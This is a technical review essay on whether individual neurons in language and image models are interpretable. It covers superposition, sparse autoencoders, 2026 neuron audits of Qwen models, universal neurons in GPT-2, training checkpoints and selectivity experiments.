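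The researchers found one neuron that was active on French text and little else, and another that was active on six unrelated phrases. In general, the early layers seemed to use combinations of polysemantic neurons, as superposition predicts, while the middle layers had some neurons that looked dedicated to a single context. A neuron that is active on six phrases can't show which of them is present, but if two such neurons have only one phrase in common, both being active identifies that phrase.

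Sparse probing starts from a list of concepts, so it can find a French neuron without showing what fraction of all neurons are like it. Bricken and colleagues instead examined neurons without selecting them by concept, in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A person also rated the neurons' interpretability on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, which according to Cammarata means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

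As an alternative, they trained sparse autoencoders to approximate the layer's activations as

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a feature's direction, with one entry per neuron, and each f is that feature's strength at the current token. Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues found these features much easier to interpret than the neurons. They took no position on whether the model is made of such features or the features are only a convenient description.

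They ask that people can say when each unit is active and what it does downstream, and that the units together explain a significant portion of what the layer does. Neurons meet the last requirement perfectly, because the layer's output is by definition the sum of their contributions, while autoencoder features meet it only approximately. Most of the field accepted this loss of accuracy because neurons seemed to do badly on the other two requirements. A result published the same year supported this view, with only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL being well described.

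The median score of 0 came from a model that was an extreme case. GPT-2 small has 72 times as many neurons, spread across 12 layers, so its later neurons can use the outputs of earlier ones.

### The case for neurons in 2026

Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons need be no larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Cammarata went much further in October 2026, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start. The essay rests partly on preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B:

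- About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% had two related jobs.
- Between 2% and 4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, up to trillions of parameters. In some small samples examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, calls the remaining 2–4% arbitrary mixtures. This is a stronger claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron that nobody has understood yet might not be arbitrary.

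The rest of the argument comes largely from image models. The best-known example of superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where a feature for cars appeared to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. If the network were storing the car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combined activity, and none does. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

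Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with newer architectural improvements on the same data and found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The two models were the same size, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the difference.

Unlike Cammarata's account, superposition predicts that a network with fewer neurons will pack more unrelated concepts into each one. Cammarata trained versions of the image model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts instead, such as many kinds of car rather than one kind. According to Africa's summary, layers that Cammarata restricted to very few neurons also seemed to stay interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. These are good tests of the theory, but they rely on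 human judgments of what is interpretable, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

#### Goodfire's measurements

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues published a more technical study in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A shared expert also runs on every token.

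Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. At each token, the selected experts of a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability of the right token would typically fall by about 6% of its value.

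Next, the researchers counted the distinct functions of each neuron. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the neuron's output. They grouped these small circuits into clusters called modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for "Tornado". The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

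This way of counting uses more information than a list of top-activating texts provides. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the same earlier neurons cause the activation and the same later neurons respond to it, and two texts that look alike can belong to different modes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also replaced strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, much as OpenAI had done for its ablation score. This repaired some of the damage from switching the neuron off, reaching 73% of the maximum repair possible in the test.

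#### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap revisited three objections to interpreting single neurons: that one neuron is active on unrelated inputs, that a network represents a concept differently from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it.

They used the J-lens to interpret a neuron's output vector. The J-lens averages Jacobians, which are tables of slopes, over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). This gives one matrix per layer, which turns a vector into a list of related tokens. Unlike direct logit attribution, the J-lens partly accounts for how later layers process the vector. The average can be unreliable because some positions contribute very noisy slopes.

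Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This weakens the second objection, since it means we can compare the contributions of neurons in different layers.

Counting the concepts a neuron mixes can give a different result if we look at what it adds instead of the texts that activate it. The neuron that adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel would seem to mix computing with the Bible if we listed its activating texts, but a list of what it adds would contain only "John".

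The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons, and it includes only concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment. It therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic. A gated neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would not count. The J-lens describes vectors with tokens, so it could also miss a concept that has no word in the vocabulary.

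### What counts as one concept

These results seem to contradict earlier counts, but each study counted something different.

| Study | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Wikipedia model | Patterns in the top 25 texts | 3.6 per neuron |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Groups of similar statements about the top texts | About 5 per neuron |
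| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Main jobs | One for about 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Modes | One, or one dominant, for most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | Unrelated concepts added at once | Two in about 1% of cases or fewer |

The "John" neuron could have two patterns in the first row's sense and still add one thing in the last row's sense, though whether it adds one thing is debatable. Which John it is makes no difference for predicting the next token, but the hacker's tool and the evangelist share only a name, so someone who cares about meanings could say that the neuron mixes two concepts.

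Cammarata writes that the share of neurons with one function depends on where one sets the thresholds, for example on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one concept. Tigges and colleagues note that calling a neuron monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on such choices, so they count computational roles and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. But clustering circuits doesn't remove the choice entirely, because a clustering method still needs a rule for when two circuits are similar enough to group together.

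The tool also affects how much mixing researchers find. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to respond to unrelated things as well. Often the next word in those places was "boat", but the tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

"Related offshoots" are harder to interpret. The Titanic neuron activates more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump does the same for MAGA hats and people around him. These links are convincing, but someone who knows that two groups of texts share a neuron and looks for a link between them will find one fairly often, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random sentences.

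A simple control would be to combine texts from two randomly chosen neurons, hide this from the raters, and count how often they describe the result as one job with related offshoots. The estimate of 90% would be impressive if that rate were 5%, but if it were 60%, much of the estimate could reflect the raters' ingenuity. Watching a neuron develop during training, as in the "diy" example, provides another kind of evidence, because the order in which the responses appeared doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is related.

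#### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

A neuron that does several things might still be usable if we could divide it. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this for image models such as DINOv2. Like Goodfire's modes, their method assumes that different concepts reach a neuron by different routes. It has four steps:

1. Find the image regions that activate the neuron most.
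2. For each region, multiply the neuron's input weights by the inputs, entry by entry, to see which inputs drive the activation.
3. Group the regions by these contributions. The clustering program decides how many groups there are.
4. Make one subunit per group, and give it the weights for the inputs that mainly serve that group. Divide all other weights equally.

Suppose a neuron has input weights (2, 3, 1). Dogs activate the first input, violins the second, and both activate the third. We can split the neuron into a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). For a picture of a dog with inputs (1, 0, 1), the neuron's pre-activation is 3, of which the dog subunit contributes 2.5 and the violin subunit 0.5.

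The subunits always add up to the original unit, so the network behaves exactly as before, which an autoencoder can't guarantee. But any division of the weights would add up this way, even a random one, so the exact sum isn't evidence that the groups are real. That evidence has to come from the images, and Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits were more coherent than the original units and matched or beat other methods.

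The inputs have to be summed before a curved function like GELU is applied, because applying it to each part separately gives a different result. GELU turns 3 into 3.00, but if 3 is split into 2.5 and 0.5, GELU turns those into 2.48 and 0.35, which add up to only 2.83. The subunits are therefore parts of one neuron's input, not separate small neurons. The groups come only from the strongest activations, so a concept that activates the neuron weakly would not get its own subunit.

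The method would need some adaptation for GPT-2. GPT-2's neurons read from the residual stream, whose individual entries have little meaning, so tracing each neuron's input back to earlier neurons and attention heads would probably make more sense.

### Strong activations and easy negatives

If weak activations hardly matter in Qwen3.6, it is reasonable to describe only the strong ones. Tigges and colleagues observe that the model depends more on stronger activations, and that they can describe these more precisely. Cammarata adds that including weak activations mostly increases the number of related things a neuron seems to do, and rarely makes a readable neuron unreadable.

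But a small average rise in loss doesn't guarantee that the weak activations are unimportant everywhere. Suppose again that the loss is 2.0, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If the whole rise came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the right answer about 1/330 of the probability it gave before. Nothing suggests that the damage was this concentrated, but the average alone can't rule it out. Rare and unusual texts are also the ones that testingthewaters considers most important for interpretability.

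The figure of 95% depends on the comparison with random text. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado but is described as "US states". Every passage about Colorado fits this description. If one random passage in 20 mentions another state, the judge will be right about 95% of the random passages, and its accuracy on an equal mix of Colorado and random passages will be 97.5%. The description would pass despite being wrong about 49 of the 50 states. If the inactive passages were all about other states, the accuracy would drop to 50%.

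Accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor measure of how often a description raises false alarms in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 100, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of these passages and 95% of the rest. In 10,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages will strongly activate the neuron.

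The other two tests are harder to pass by luck. A description can replace activations token by token only if it identifies the right words as well as the right topic. The descriptions must also capture much of what activates the neurons, since texts written from them activated the neurons more strongly than any ordinary text in the collection. A description that is too broad could still pass the writing test. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, the description "US states" could pass because a text about all the states would include Colorado. Near-miss sentences like those that exposed errors in OpenAI's descriptions would be a useful addition.

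Random directions are another important control, since they seemed as meaningful as individual units in BERT, and Heap and colleagues recommend routine use of randomized baselines. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of modes. If a random mixture of neurons also usually had one dominant mode, the count would reflect the clustering method or the texts rather than anything special about neurons. However, none of the study's three headline results directly compares neurons with random directions. The 95% figure comes from comparing active passages with random passages for the same neuron, so it isn't evidence that neurons are easier to describe than other directions.

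### More neurons per token in larger models

The anonymous group inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's first measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the group measured how many neurons it had to keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

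Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. But the number of neurons they needed went up:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
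| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons needed rises even as their share of the total falls, because the total grows faster than the share shrinks. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs 21.5% of them, while the smallest needs 37.9%, so the largest needs about 20 times as many neurons (36 × 21.5 / 37.9).

The group also questions how much Goodfire's figure of 7.8% depends on the choice of model and neurons. If the shared expert, which Goodfire left untouched, is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If all the active neurons are ranked together, it needs 12% to stay within the same loss. Both shares are larger than Goodfire's but still a small minority of the neurons.

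The neurons in an expert seem selective, meaning that few distinct tokens activate them strongly, but the group found this only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering program sorted the tokens instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. This explanation may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and the group hasn't run the check there.

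These results are preliminary. They come from an anonymous group's first post, dated November 28, 2026, and no one has yet repeated them. The pattern is consistent across four families, though, and anyone can check it because the models are open.

The post's title, *LLMs are not already clean*, claims more than its measurements show. The post measures how many neurons a model needs, not how many concepts each neuron mixes. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each one had a single clear job. The counts do challenge the hope that readable neurons would make a whole network easy to understand, because nobody can read a list of 286,000 neurons for every token. The group says it is now working on a study that tests Cammarata's 90% figure directly.

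Some of the largest research teams no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how those components interact. It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model behaved badly or detecting problems that don't show up in its written reasoning.

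Lindsey's reasons for the change concern urgency more than neurons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to look at internal activations. The change therefore isn't evidence against Cammarata's claims. If those claims hold up, the older aim would be more realistic than it looked when these teams moved away from it.

### Whether any of this applies to GPT-2

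Nobody appears to have run the 2026 measurements on GPT-2. Cammarata and Goodfire studied Qwen models, the Anthropic Fellows' "John" neuron is in Llama, and the four dense families in the 23-model study are all much newer than GPT-2.

The smallest Gemma 3 model is a rough guide to GPT-2 small because the two have almost exactly the same number of neurons. The Gemma model needs about 14,000 neurons per token, or 37.9% of its total, which implies a total of about 37,000. If GPT-2 small needed the same share, descriptions based on strong activations would leave out more of what its neurons do than they would in Goodfire's model. But Gemma's neurons are gated and its training was very different, so GPT-2 small's share could easily be higher or lower.

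Cammarata credits architectural improvements with making the deep layers of image models readable, and GPT-2 has an older architecture. Its neurons could therefore be messier than Qwen's, even if Cammarata is right about both superposition and newer models. The 1.7% figure for GPT-2 XL doesn't settle whether they are, because it came from one attempt to describe each neuron with 2023 tools.

The first new measurement would be easy. It requires running text through GPT-2, keeping only the strongest activations in each layer at every token, setting the rest to zero, and recording how much the loss rises as fewer are kept. Counting modes and having agents write descriptions would take more work, but the published GPT-2 XL descriptions would provide a baseline for the largest version.

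## What other training runs and earlier checkpoints add

Switching off a neuron in a finished model can show what the neuron does now, but not why training produced it. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), the researcher Naomi Saphra argues that without the training history, it is hard to tell a useful explanation from a pleasing story. She opens with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans believed that the nesting bird fed the cuckoo chick out of hospitality. However closely they watched, they needed an account of how cuckoos evolved to see that the nesting bird was being tricked.

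A neuron may exist because the finished model uses it, or it may be left over from an earlier stage of training, as the human tailbone is left over from a tail. It may also be a by-product that never helped, which Saphra compares to junk DNA. Leftovers are plausible in language models because a model first learns to predict the next word from the last few words and picks up longer-range grammar only later.

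In the simplest case, two experiments would tell these explanations apart:

| Why the neuron exists | Removing it from the finished model | Preventing it early in training |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | Hurts | Hurts |
| It is left over | Makes little difference | Hurts |
| It is a by-product | Makes little difference | Makes little difference |

With only the finished model, a researcher can fill in just the middle column, which is the same for a leftover and a by-product. Removing a useful neuron also makes little difference if the model has a backup for it, so a useful neuron can look like a leftover or a by-product.

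### Leftover units in image classifiers

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, ran both kinds of experiment on image classifiers. They wanted to explain why networks have many units that respond most strongly to one class of image, even though removing those units does little harm. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and measured the units' selectivity after each epoch, or pass through the training data. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It stayed high in the last layers, but in the early and middle layers it then fell within three to five epochs, though not to zero.

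Removing the most selective units from the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the difference was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. Removing random units did even more damage at every stage, so the selective units were never the most important in those layers.

Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. Networks that had the penalty from the start ended up significantly less accurate, but those that had it only from epoch 5 did about as well as networks without it. Together with the harmless removals, this is what we would expect if selectivity is useful early in training and remains after the network no longer needs it.

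The researchers suspect that the selective units are crude shortcuts to the answer, which all the layers learn together while the network still behaves almost linearly. They don't know how the shortcuts help later learning. The penalty might also disturb the first epochs in ways that have little to do with selectivity. The result is about a whole class of units in image models, so it makes leftovers in GPT-2 more plausible but doesn't identify any.

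### Which questions need the history

The natural reply to Saphra is that understanding what GPT-2 does now doesn't require knowing how it got there. If changing a neuron's activation changes the output as a description of the neuron predicts, the neuron has the role described, whatever its history. Many researchers consider such causal claims central to the field. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) found that the narrowest technical meaning of "mechanistic" interpretability requires a causal claim, while a broader meaning covers any study of a model's internals.

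Saphra's essay concedes that causal claims require interventions, and that a finished model is enough to show that a neuron activates when some property is present. It objects that interventions often test only a few kinds of behavior and can put the model in states it never normally enters. Those are real problems, but looking at earlier checkpoints doesn't solve them. A neuron that was necessary early in training may be useless by the end, and only an experiment on the finished model can show that.

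The two sides are mostly right about different questions:

| Question about a neuron | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Which texts activate it? | The finished model |
| Does the model use it on those texts? | Interventions on the finished model |
| Would another training run have produced it? | Models trained from other starting points |
| Why do two different responses share one neuron? | Checkpoints |
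| Did the model need it in order to learn? | Training runs that prevent it |

Saphra gives an example from her own research in which the finished models were not enough to explain a result. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points, and the results fell into clusters that generalized differently. The team suspected that some runs had become trapped in a worse solution, but those runs might instead have been slow, still at a stage that every run passes through. Checkpoints showed that models near the center of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

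*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) points out a weakness in the comparison with evolution: a Darwinian account of training makes very different predictions depending on what we take to be competing for survival. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, and what survives or disappears could be a neuron, a circuit or something else. The term "leftover" neuron is therefore only as clear as the test used to identify one, such as the two experiments in the first table.

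### Neurons with counterparts in other models

Gurnee and colleagues compared their five copies of GPT-2 medium, labeled a to e, to find out whether another training run would have produced the same neuron. They ran 100 million tokens of varied text through all five. They then correlated the activations of each neuron in model a with those of every neuron in the other four models, which made about 39 billion pairs.

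With so many candidates, almost any neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons, made by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix. This is roughly a rotation of the layer, so it keeps the information but scrambles the neurons. They then calculated

excess correlation = average over the four other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

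An invented neuron in model a might have these matches:

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match among neurons | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Best match among random mixtures | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one qualifies. A neuron with averages of 0.75 and 0.40 would not qualify, even though it has a close match in every model, because a random mixture already matches it quite well. They acknowledge having no principled reason to choose 0.5.

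In model a, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, although the paper gives the share as 1.23%. In GPT-2 small the share was 4.16%, or roughly 1,500 neurons, so the smaller model has more universal neurons in number as well as share. One of the paper's explanations is that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has about as many neurons as GPT-2 small and its share was only 1.26%.

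Neurons with a good match in one model usually had one in all four. On average, a neuron's best match scored only 0.05 higher in the most favorable model than in the least favorable one. The matches also tended to be at a similar depth.

Universal neurons also typically had large weights and a strongly negative bias, so their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very high. We would expect this from a neuron that responds to one specific feature. Other neurons' pre-activations typically followed a bell curve, with no clear gap between on and off.

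### Six families

To classify the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example by whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains:

share explained = 1 − (average variance within the two groups / total variance)

The average weights each group by its share of the tokens. For example, if 10 of 100 tokens follow a comma, and an invented neuron has an activation of 5 on eight of those ten and 0 everywhere else, its total variance is 1.84. The variance is 4 within the comma group and 0 within the other group, so the weighted average is 0.4. The label therefore explains 1 − 0.4/1.84, or 78%, of the variance.

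With these tests and some reading by hand, they found six common families:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | The most common family, mostly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | Found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Most often in layers 4 to 6 |
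| Position | Certain positions in the text, whatever it says | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout the model |
| Semantic | A topic, place or language, such as places in Canada or medical abstracts | Many examples, hard to test automatically |

The previous-token family shows how much the results depend on the tests. The researchers happened to notice one neuron whose activation depended on the previous token, so they shifted their labels by one token, reran the tests, and found many more. They think they missed many readable semantic neurons because they had no automatic labels for most topics.

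The families of neurons that respond to single words seem redundant, because GPT-2 already turns each token into a vector before the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons extend the model's vocabulary table. The word "on" has four separate tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, and some near-duplicate neurons respond to these variants differently.

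The number of near-duplicate neurons surprised the researchers. Model a had 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. They list several possible explanations. Some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful. The training penalty on large weights might also favor duplicates, because splitting an output weight of 2 evenly between two neurons reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2, though the second neuron needs its own input weights. The duplicates may also differ on rare texts, or make independent errors that average out. Very few neurons had nearly identical weights, which favors the last two explanations.

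### What it means to have no counterpart

Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behavior. The result shows that the neurons in one training run are a poor guide to those in another. It is much weaker evidence about whether a neuron has a meaning, because a neuron with a clear meaning can have no counterpart in other runs.

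Two models may divide the same subject differently. Suppose a neuron in model a responds to k equally rare words, while model b has a separate neuron for each word. If each word makes up a share p of the text, the correlation between the broad neuron and any of the narrow ones is

(p − k·p²) / √( k·p·(1 − k·p) · p·(1 − p) )

which is close to 1/√k when the words are rare. For two words this is 0.71, and for five it is 0.45, which is too low for a universal neuron even before subtracting the baseline. The five words could be the names of five Canadian cities. A person would find the neurons in both models easy to describe, but the test would call none of them universal.

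A neuron may also lack a match in other training runs because only its model learned what it responds to. The web contains far more names and set phrases than GPT-2 can learn, and which ones a model learns may depend partly on its random starting point. One model could have a useful neuron for a minor football club that the others lack. If another model represents a concept with several neurons together, no single neuron in it will be a good match.

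Having a counterpart in another model doesn't prove that a neuron is useful, either. All five models had the same architecture and training text, so they could easily share a by-product. They could also share leftovers from earlier in training. Ranadive and colleagues saw their pattern in averages over ten training runs, so a passing stage can leave similar traces each time.

The six families come from neurons selected for having counterparts, so they don't show how many of the other neurons in GPT-2 medium would pass the same tests. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in newer models are readable, readable neurons must be far more common than universal ones, and these results don't rule that out.

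### Universal neurons during training

Saphra recommends applying any analysis to several checkpoints, and one of her suggested sources is Stanford's Mistral project, which trained the copies of GPT-2 that Gurnee and colleagues used. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, did this for five copies of GPT-2 small, at checkpoints 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. They repeated the search for universal neurons on 5 million tokens, with three different cutoffs for the excess correlation:

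| Training steps | Cutoff of 0.6 | Cutoff of 0.5 | Cutoff of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

The share of neurons with a counterpart depends much more on the cutoff than on the stage of training. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share, which means many neurons have a partial counterpart that the usual cutoff misses. The shares at 0.5 are higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues reported for a finished GPT-2 small, probably because the two studies count differently. Nandan and colleagues compared model a with one other model at a time and averaged the resulting shares instead of the correlations.

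They conclude that universal neurons emerge early, because the models already had 83% as many at the first checkpoint as at the last. But most of the increase therefore happened before the first checkpoint, so studying how these neurons form would require checkpoints from the first quarter of training.

More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at later ones. In the last two layers it was consistently above 90%, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. Some of the changes may be trivial, since a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 stops counting as universal even though it has barely changed. Correlating each neuron with itself at earlier checkpoints would measure stability more directly, and would also work for neurons without counterparts in other training runs.

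Nandan and colleagues also set universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions changed a lot, and by far the most when they removed universal neurons from the first layer. Many of those probably respond to single words, so later layers would lose basic information about the text. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect.

That last result is hard to believe as stated. According to the paper, the researchers removed all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the model's neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model, which is about the same size, needs 38% of its neurons at each token to keep its loss nearly unchanged. The researchers also call the non-universal neurons a control group. If that group was only as large as the universal one, the result would be much less surprising but would still suggest that universal neurons matter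 more than average. Their large weights alone might explain some of the difference.

### How a neuron acquires a second meaning

Checkpoints can also show how one neuron came to have several responses. One detector for "iy" became a detector for "diy" and then "do it yourself", a kind of growth Cammarata calls "recursive generalization". In this account, each new response branches off from a similar existing one, even if the last has nothing obvious in common with the first. Cammarata and colleagues first described the pattern in image models in 2021, before Cammarata had watched any neurons grow during training. More recently, Cammarata retrained the InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least readable neurons, which also seemed to develop new responses close to their existing ones.

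The way training updates weights gives some reason to expect this. On each token, the change to a neuron's input weights is proportional to the slope of GELU at its pre-activation, and the change to its output weights is proportional to its activation. At a pre-activation of 1, the slope is about 1.08. At −3, the slope is about −0.01 and the activation is also close to zero. A neuron therefore learns almost entirely from texts on which its pre-activation isn't strongly negative. The letters "diy" contain "iy", so the neuron would already have been active on them. To start responding strongly to "do it yourself", it would also have needed to be somewhat active on that phrase, perhaps because earlier layers had come to represent the phrase and its abbreviation similarly.

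Comparing checkpoints would be a good way to test superposition in GPT-2. If a neuron's new responses grow out of its old ones, a text that strongly activates the neuron for the first time at one checkpoint should usually have activated it weakly at the checkpoint before, and should resemble something the neuron already responded to. If a network assigns unrelated concepts to the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, the new texts needn't resemble the old ones. The published examples fit the first account, but they were chosen because they make sense, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

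Even a complete training history wouldn't show how the finished model uses the neuron. The model might have stopped using the response to "iy" earlier in training, or might still rely on it for names and abbreviations. To find out, a researcher would have to change the neuron's activation on such texts in the finished model.

Safety researchers already use this kind of comparison. In Shone and Dunlap's search for hidden behaviors, the original model served as the earlier checkpoint.

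### Raising and lowering selectivity

Checkpoints only record what happened during training. To find out whether a network needs a certain kind of neuron, researchers have to change the training itself. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain in *Selectivity considered harmful* why removing neurons after training isn't enough. The rest of the network has developed around those neurons, so removing one shows how well the trained network performs without it, not how well the network would have performed if it had never learned such a neuron.

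They trained image classifiers with an extra term in the objective, which Ranadive and colleagues later adopted:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training minimizes the loss, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalizes them. With α = −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, and reducing the selectivity to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13.

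For ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were:

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with no extra term |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 (no extra term) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5 | Higher | About 25% |

Cutting selectivity by more than a third improved accuracy by two points, and cutting it by two thirds did not lower accuracy. Accuracy began to fall when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting. In a second network, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of 20 and lost only about 2% in accuracy.

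The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective mixtures, and found that the penalty had made these less selective too.

So a network can learn to classify pictures well with far fewer class-selective units than it normally develops. This seems to conflict with the finding that suppressing selectivity from the start hurts, but that experiment used a larger network and the full ImageNet. Leavitt and Morcos also saw damage when they suppressed selectivity strongly.

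However, their measure of selectivity only captures how strongly a unit prefers a single class. In CIFAR-10, the dataset for the second network, six of the ten classes are animals. A unit with an activation of 1 on every animal and 0 on everything else would be easy to describe, but its average on the classes other than its favorite is 5/9, so its selectivity is only (1 − 5/9) / (1 + 5/9), or about 0.29. The experiments therefore show that networks can work with fewer detectors for single classes, but don't show that they can work without readable units. A language model has no such classes, so a similar experiment on GPT-2 would need another measure, such as how concentrated a neuron's activation is on a few kinds of text.

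### Making neurons compete

Other researchers have changed training to make neurons more readable. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) describes language models with a different activation function, called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

GELU acts on each neuron separately. SoLU multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by its softmax share, and the shares in a layer add up to 1, so a larger share for one neuron leaves less for the others. Suppose one neuron in a layer of eight has a pre-activation of 4 and the rest have 0. Its share is 0.89, and SoLU outputs 3.5. If instead four neurons have a pre-activation of 2 and the rest have 0, each of the four has a share of 0.22, and SoLU outputs only 0.44 for each. The two patterns are equally long as vectors, but SoLU shrinks the one spread over four neurons much more. This encourages the model to represent a concept with its own neuron.

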